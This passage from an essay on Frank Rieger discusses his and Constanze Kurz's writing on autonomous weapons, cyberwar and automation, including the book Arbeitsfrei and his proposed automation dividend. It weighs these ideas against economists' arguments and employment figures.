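In 2012 Rieger turned to physical weapons, writing an essay on what future wars would look like and interviewing the American novelist Daniel Suarez for FAZ. The interview was about Suarez's thriller *Kill Decision*, in which nobody can tell who is behind attacks by autonomous drones. *Drone developments*, a short blog note, lists both pieces.

American forces already seemed to attack targets by tapping a phone, locating it and firing a missile at it. Rieger suggested that the logical next step was to program the phone's identification number into the drone. He also asked how many 10,000-dollar drones somebody might use to clear the way for a deal worth billions.

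Suarez thought that NATO countries would for now officially keep humans involved in decisions to kill, but that several pressures worked against this. Drones already recorded more video than people could watch. An opponent could jam the radio link to a remote-controlled drone, whereas an autonomous one needs no link. Governments would also like a weapon whose use they could deny. The war in Ukraine has since confirmed the point about jamming, as both sides responded to it by developing drones that can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target.

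The two men disagreed about whether a treaty could help. Rieger doubted that governments would agree on one before the situation became really dangerous. He argued that nuclear deterrence had worked because each side knew whom to strike back at, and that this logic fails when the victim cannot identify the attacker. Suarez was more hopeful, because political and business leaders would be the preferred targets and so had a reason to sign. He insisted that a treaty should also protect ordinary citizens, who cannot afford defences against drones.

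Rieger set out his own position the following year in "Technologie als Waffe" ("Technology as a weapon"), written with Constanze Kurz for *High-Tech-Kriege*, a collection from the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a foundation close to the German Green party. Kurz and Rieger demanded that humans keep the decision to kill, even if machines one day make fewer mistakes. Their main reason was political. An army needs many people willing to fight, while autonomous weapons could give a small group unprecedented military or police power.

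Kurz and Rieger also doubted that a robot could follow the rules of war. Engineers assumed they could program it to obey its rules of engagement, which define when a soldier may use force. Kurz and Rieger argued that programmers would in practice reduce these rules to what software can represent, and that it is extremely difficult on a battlefield to tell a fighter from a civilian or a wounded soldier. They made an exception for automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles, because these operate within narrow limits of space and time.

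The political scientist Herfried Münkler took the opposite view of remotely controlled drones in the same volume. He argued that a distant operator can keep circling a target until he is sure it is not a wedding party, so drones had probably reduced civilian deaths. He also thought their critics were defending an outdated ideal of heroic combat. Kurz and Rieger cited a 2013 study with ties to the military that found a higher rate of civilian casualties from drones than from conventional strikes. Their evidence is better because it concerns actual casualties, whereas Münkler relied mainly on what the technology should make possible. But his argument does not contradict their main demand, because the operator he describes is human.

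Kurz and Rieger wrote that air forces everywhere were probably training their last generation of pilots for crewed combat aircraft. That forecast was premature, as air forces are still training such pilots thirteen years later.

The second half of the chapter applies the same thinking to computer networks. Snowden's documents described how the British intelligence agency GCHQ had broken into a subsidiary of the Belgian telephone company Belgacom. The victim could not be sure that GCHQ only wanted to spy, because an intruder who controls a network can also sabotage it. Ordinary arms control does not work for digital weapons, since a country's whole arsenal fits on a memory card smaller than a fingernail. Kurz and Rieger therefore proposed an international ban on using such weapons against civilian systems, which would cover spying and installing backdoors as well as sabotage.

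This proposal avoids the hopeless task of counting weapons, but breaches of the ban are hard to punish if nobody can prove who carried out an attack, a problem Kurz and Rieger had described themselves. They did not explain how to enforce the ban.

### Alternativlos

Rieger makes the podcast Alternativlos with Felix von Leitner, a programmer and security consultant known as "Fefe" from his widely read political blog. The title, a word Chancellor Angela Merkel used to defend her policies, means "without alternative". The two discuss technology and politics at far greater length than a newspaper page allows. The 41st episode, *über Kryptowährungen, künstliche Intelligenz, Verantwortung und die Weltlage* (2017), lasts almost three hours and covers cryptocurrencies, artificial intelligence, responsibility and the state of the world.

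The long format suits a problem Rieger raised at the 2015 congress. He said a scandal too complicated to explain on one printed page hardly counts as a scandal any more, and he thought this was one reason Snowden's disclosures had led to so little action. In the same talk he credited the hacker community with essentially creating the world of podcasts, which he said now reached many more people with political education than earlier forms had. He exaggerated the community's role, since broadcasters and bloggers elsewhere also had a large part in creating podcasts.

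The 2017 episode on artificial intelligence came out almost five years before ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what Rieger thinks of current systems.

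## The books with Constanze Kurz and the argument about automation

Constanze Kurz, Rieger's fellow spokesperson and co-author of his three books, is a computer scientist born in East Berlin in 1974. According to DW's *Talking Germany* (2015), a note on a television interview with her, she began studying economics because it seemed sensible in the years after German reunification, then switched to computing. She wrote her dissertation on electronic voting, also the subject of the Nedap report she produced with Rieger.

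According to London Speaker Bureau's *Dr. Constanze Kurz*, she was a technical expert for the Constitutional Court in the case against data retention, the compulsory storage of customers' connection records. She sat on a Bundestag commission on the internet and digital society from 2010 to 2013 and joined the digital rights news site netzpolitik.org in 2015.

Their first book, *Die Datenfresser* ("The data eaters"), came out in 2011, and Transmediale calls it a bestseller. According to its subtitle, given in full in Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek's *Constanze Kurz*, the book is about how internet companies and the state swallow our personal data and how we can regain control of it. The subtitle gives companies equal weight with the state, which had been Rieger's main subject in the 2005 essay. It is also more hopeful than that essay's declaration of surrender.

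*Cyberwar* (2018) returns to the digital weapons that Kurz and Rieger had discussed in their 2013 chapter on war, and describes what people must do to protect their data, their money and the infrastructure they depend on. In a related talk at re:publica in 2019, Rieger argued that the internet and people's own devices had become conflict zones in which users' rights counted as collateral damage. He cited, for example, the habit of dismissing protesters as "remote-controlled", as had happened to opponents of climate policy and of Article 13, a disputed part of the European Union's copyright reform. Kurz and Rieger had also discussed such topics at the club's congress in December 2018. pretalx's *Constanze Kurz*, a page from the conference programme, lists both among the five speakers in a 140-minute review of the club's year.

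### Following the bread

The book between these two, *Arbeitsfrei*, is about work. Its title is the ordinary German word for having the day off and literally means "free of work". Kurz and Rieger (2013) set out to visit "the machines that replace us". They chose bread as their example because food production had already gone through waves of automation as large as those they expected in other industries.

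The route starts on a farm and continues to a large agricultural business, a factory that builds combine harvesters, the mills and their engineers, and a bakery. Kurz and Rieger then look at the automated presses that print packaging and advertising, at an oil refinery, because almost everything in a modern economy depends on oil, and finally at the warehouse. Rieger took the photographs that open the first eight chapters, so he evidently saw many of these places himself.

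The second half of the book covers driverless cars, drones, robots that build robots, and finally the automation of mental work. Kurz and Rieger compare their method to that of a hacker, who analyses a system before trying to use it. They had taken the same approach to the voting computers.

Shortly after the book was published, Kurz and Rieger described one of the new robots, Baxter, in the Berlin newspaper taz. A worker taught Baxter by showing it what to do, and its face looked sad when something went wrong. That December, the newspaper's introduction to Hans Hütt's review of the book called it "the futurist manifesto of the 21st century". This is high praise but an odd description, because half of the book is about flour, machinery and logistics.

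### Speed, cost and power

Kurz and Rieger argue in the introduction that how hard a new technology hits a society depends largely on how quickly it spreads and how many people it affects. Mechanical looms and spinning machines made experienced English weavers and spinners practically superfluous within a few years, because unskilled workers could operate the machines after brief instruction. Some displaced workers destroyed the machines. In Kurz and Rieger's view, the real cause of the unrest was economic. New laws had turned common land, on which the landless had grown food, into private property, partly so that a few owners could use machines on larger fields.

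Whether a machine replaces a particular worker depends on cost. A worker can compete with an ever cheaper machine by accepting lower pay, but Kurz and Rieger think wages should at least be enough to live on. Once the machine costs less than such a wage, it replaces the worker. Companies often rebuild the whole production process to suit machines, as with an industrial baking line, instead of having a machine copy the worker. They then compare the cost of the old process with that of the new one.

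Kurz and Rieger use the cotton gin, a machine invented in 1793 that combs the seeds out of harvested cotton, to illustrate that the gains from automation go to whoever has the power to claim them. An enslaved worker needed a ten-hour day to clean barely a pound by hand, and the gin raised this output by up to 25 times. The number of slaves had been falling because they brought in little profit on ordinary farms, but the gin made cotton enormously lucrative. People still had to plant and pick the crop by hand, so the vast new fields needed many more workers. Meanwhile, cheap cloth from British mills meant that the poor no longer had to patch every garment until it fell apart.

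The example supports their point well. The same invention led to better clothes for poor people in Britain and to the enslavement of many more people in America, though nothing in the machine itself required the second result. However, Kurz and Rieger write misleadingly that the abduction of new slaves from Africa rose year by year. The United States banned the import of slaves from 1808, and the enslaved population grew after that mainly through births.

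They use farming to illustrate the scale of the change. In the early 19th century, a German farmer with a horse and a steel plough could feed a handful of people, whereas a farmer today feeds hundreds. A hundred and fifty years ago, more than half of all adults worked on farms, in mills or in bakeries, while fewer than five percent of people now work in agriculture. This comparison exaggerates the fall somewhat, because the later figure leaves out millers and bakers, but the fall was still huge.

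It also took generations, and most of the people who left farming found other work. Kurz and Rieger know this, so their forecast depends on speed. They expected equally large changes in very many occupations, but much faster and more radical ones.

They also worried about the quality of the jobs that remain. Skilled workers become machine minders who work at the machine's pace and do whatever it cannot yet do cheaply, and their knowledge gradually disappears. But they did not think the future had to be bleak. They quote a saying attributed to the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, that machines should do every job they can so that people are free for more interesting and creative work. The book closes with thoughts on how to replace people fairly.

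### The automation dividend

Rieger had already made a proposal of his own in the FAZ on 18 May 2012, under the headline that robots must secure our pensions. If robots and algorithms replace people as workers, he wrote, they should also replace them as taxpayers. He wanted to move the tax system gradually towards an indirect tax on non-human work and use the proceeds to pay everyone a basic income, which he called an automation dividend. He argued that nobody would then have to fear losing a job to a machine, and that a country that welcomed automation would gain a historic competitive advantage.

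Rieger saw that money would not solve everything, since many people become depressed or bored without regular and meaningful activity. He thought they could find plenty to do in social work, the arts and reviving towns and landscapes, which the market pays too little for.

Germany finances its pensions largely from wages, so replacing workers with machines can reduce the money available for them. Suppose a bakery has ten employees who each earn 40,000 euros a year, and social contributions amount to 40 percent of wages, or 160,000 euros. If new machines allow the bakery to manage with four employees, contributions fall to 64,000 euros, although it sells as much bread as before. Now suppose the state instead takes 20 percent of value added, meaning the bakery's sales minus the flour, energy and other supplies it buys. If value added is 800,000 euros, the state receives 160,000 euros both before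 and after the machines are installed.

The levy also affects whether the bakery saves money by replacing employees with machines. Under the old system, dismissing six people saves 240,000 euros in wages and 96,000 in contributions, so the machines pay off if they cost less than 336,000 euros a year. Under the levy, they must cost less than 240,000, assuming the bakery cannot deduct their cost from its value added. Machines costing 300,000 euros a year would therefore replace the six employees only because the old system taxes people and not machines.

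A Swiss government report warns that both a robot tax and a wider base for employers' contributions could slow productivity by limiting investment in the most productive technologies. This is a fair objection to the levy. If the state takes a fifth of the extra value added when the bakery's new machines let it bake more bread, some worthwhile machines will no longer be profitable. The report is more favourable to raising value-added tax, which companies can reclaim on the machines they buy. But consumers bear that tax, including the pensioners Rieger wanted to protect.

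A tax on each robot has a different problem, which is defining when a machine has replaced a worker. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates suggested in 2017 that a robot doing a person's job should cost its owner similar taxes, an idea that the European Parliament declined to pursue, according to *Eine Rentenreform ohne den Faktor KI ist nicht zu Ende gedacht* (2026), an opinion piece from the German financial company MLP. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a related tax on jobs that AI agents have "fully replaced". The Taiwanese public finance professor 陳 (2026), in *向未來課稅？*, objects that nobody can say what full replacement means, because a company that introduces AI reorganises its whole way of working instead of just replacing one worker with one robot. Kurz and Rieger had observed the same thing in factories. This is a good reason to prefer Rieger's indirect tax, which does not require counting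 robots.

The size of the dividend is the harder question. A basic income of 1,000 euros a month for everyone in Germany would cost about a trillion euros a year, more than a fifth of the country's economic output. It could replace some existing benefits, but the remaining cost would be large unless automation made the country much richer.

### Inequality or mass unemployment

Many economists reject the assumption that paid work is running out. In *Digitalisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit*, Südekum (2018) expected digital technology to increase inequality and hold down middle-range wages, but not to cause mass unemployment. He criticised newspapers' use of a well-known study by Frey and Osborne, which put 47 percent of American jobs at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could do, but companies compare costs when deciding whether to use them. Cooks, for example,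 had an automation potential of 96 percent, and cooking robots existed, but restaurants still employed cooks.

Kurz and Rieger would agree that cost determines whether companies replace workers with machines. The manufacturer of the Baxter robot, for example, closed in 2018 after disappointing sales. The disagreement is about what happens after companies adopt the machines. Südekum argued that higher productivity lowers prices, so customers buy more. Suppose machines double what each worker produces. If sales rise by half, the company needs only three quarters of its workers, but if sales triple, it needs half as many again.

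This explains why automation affected employment so differently in bread and cotton. People eat only so much bread, however cheap it becomes, so farming shed workers, while demand for cheap cloth seemed almost unlimited. Bread therefore illustrates how automation works, but it can't reliably show how many jobs automation destroys in other industries.

Südekum's own example was Amazon, which increased its warehouse robots from 1,400 to 45,000 between 2014 and 2017 while tripling its staff. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amazon also took customers from other shops, whose employees are not included in the figure. He also cited a more convincing study by Dengler and Matthes, who found that German occupations with high automation potential had not done worse in employment than others between 2013 and 2016.

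The sociologist Florian Butollo (2018), in *Automatisierungsdividende und gesellschaftliche Teilhabe*, cites research that attributes the loss of 275,000 German industrial jobs between 1994 and 2014 to robots, or 23 percent of the decline in industrial employment. Companies mostly left posts empty when people retired instead of dismissing workers. Growth in services made up for the loss, but many of the new jobs were insecure and badly paid. Logistics alone employed 2.85 million people, more than three times as many as the car industry, and about half of them did low-skilled work. Kurz and Rieger had described transport and warehousing as increasingly empty of people. They were wrong about the numbers at that point, but their worry that low-wage jobs would replace skilled work fits Butollo's findings well.

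Like Rieger, both critics are concerned with how the gains from automation are distributed, but neither wants his basic income. Südekum preferred to give employees a share in their companies, because whoever owns the robots receives the profits. Butollo called for shorter working hours at full pay. He feared that employers would use a basic income as an excuse to hire people on call for very little, since the state would already guarantee workers a minimum income. Rieger's proposal needs a safeguard against this, such as keeping a minimum wage in force.

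The economic historian Aaron Benanav accepts that there are too few good jobs but blames slow economic growth rather than automation. In *Automatisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit*, Benanav (2021) argues that decades of overcapacity in manufacturing have slowed growth and that no other sector has replaced industry as its main source. Employment grows at roughly the rate of output growth minus the rate of growth in output per worker. If output grows by 3 percent and productivity by 2, employment rises by about 1 percent. If both grow by only 1 percent, employment does not rise, even though productivity is growing more slowly than before. In an interview with Jacobin (2021), Benanav pointed out that productivity would have to be rising fast if robots were really replacing workers, and it was not.

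This is the best argument against reading the job market of the 2010s as proof of automation, but it is less useful for predicting the future. Benanav also relied on the failings of machines at the time, including driverless cars that needed human help. Companies have since started regular driverless taxi services in several American cities.

### The forecasts and the job figures

In his 2005 essay, Rieger forecast that a third to a half of working-age people would lack a real paid job. The right test is the share of people without a job, because the unemployment rate leaves out those who are not looking for work. In 2005 about a third of Germans aged 15 to 64 had no job, so the lower end of the forecast was already true. By 2025 the share had fallen to less than a quarter, though the forecast was for the coming decades and could still come true. In the United States the share was a little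 under 30 percent in both years.

Unemployment figures show a similar pattern. In the United States the rate was between 4 and 5 percent for most of 2025 and about 4 percent in late 2026, although employers were hiring little. In Germany registered unemployment passed three million in August 2025, for the first time in ten years. The German economy had shrunk for two years before that increase, so Benanav's explanation fits it better than Rieger's.

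*Arbeitsfrei* gives no such percentage, but it forecast rapid change in very many occupations, and that change should have been visible in the figures by now. Driverless cars took much longer to arrive than enthusiasts expected in 2013, and most taxi and lorry drivers still have their jobs.

The chapter on mental work has aged better. Kurz and Rieger expected machine intelligence to enter everyday life in small pieces, each "dumber" than a human brain but far faster, and they thought the enormous amounts of data people produce would make this possible. They were right about the data, which today's language models learn from, but they underestimated how general the systems would be. A single model can now write software, translate and answer customers' questions.

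Employment totals cannot yet show how artificial intelligence will affect office work. Südekum had warned that it could affect wages more than industrial robots had, and Butollo thought it was wrong to assume that services would always absorb the workers industry no longer needed. Services absorbed them partly because machines could not do the work, and language models are now doing some of it.

Rieger's argument about pensions does not depend on mass unemployment. Südekum cited a projection that Germany's labour force would shrink from about 45 million people to fewer than 40 million by 2060. Even if everyone who wanted a job had one, there would be fewer wage earners to pay for more pensioners. Spencer Bastani and Daniel Waldenström, whose work was presented by the research institute IZA, think that labour could become less important than it is now as a source of income, relative to capital,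 without disappearing. Either development would be a reason to rely less on wages to fund pensions. In August 2026, MLP still described the German pension system as strictly tied to wages.
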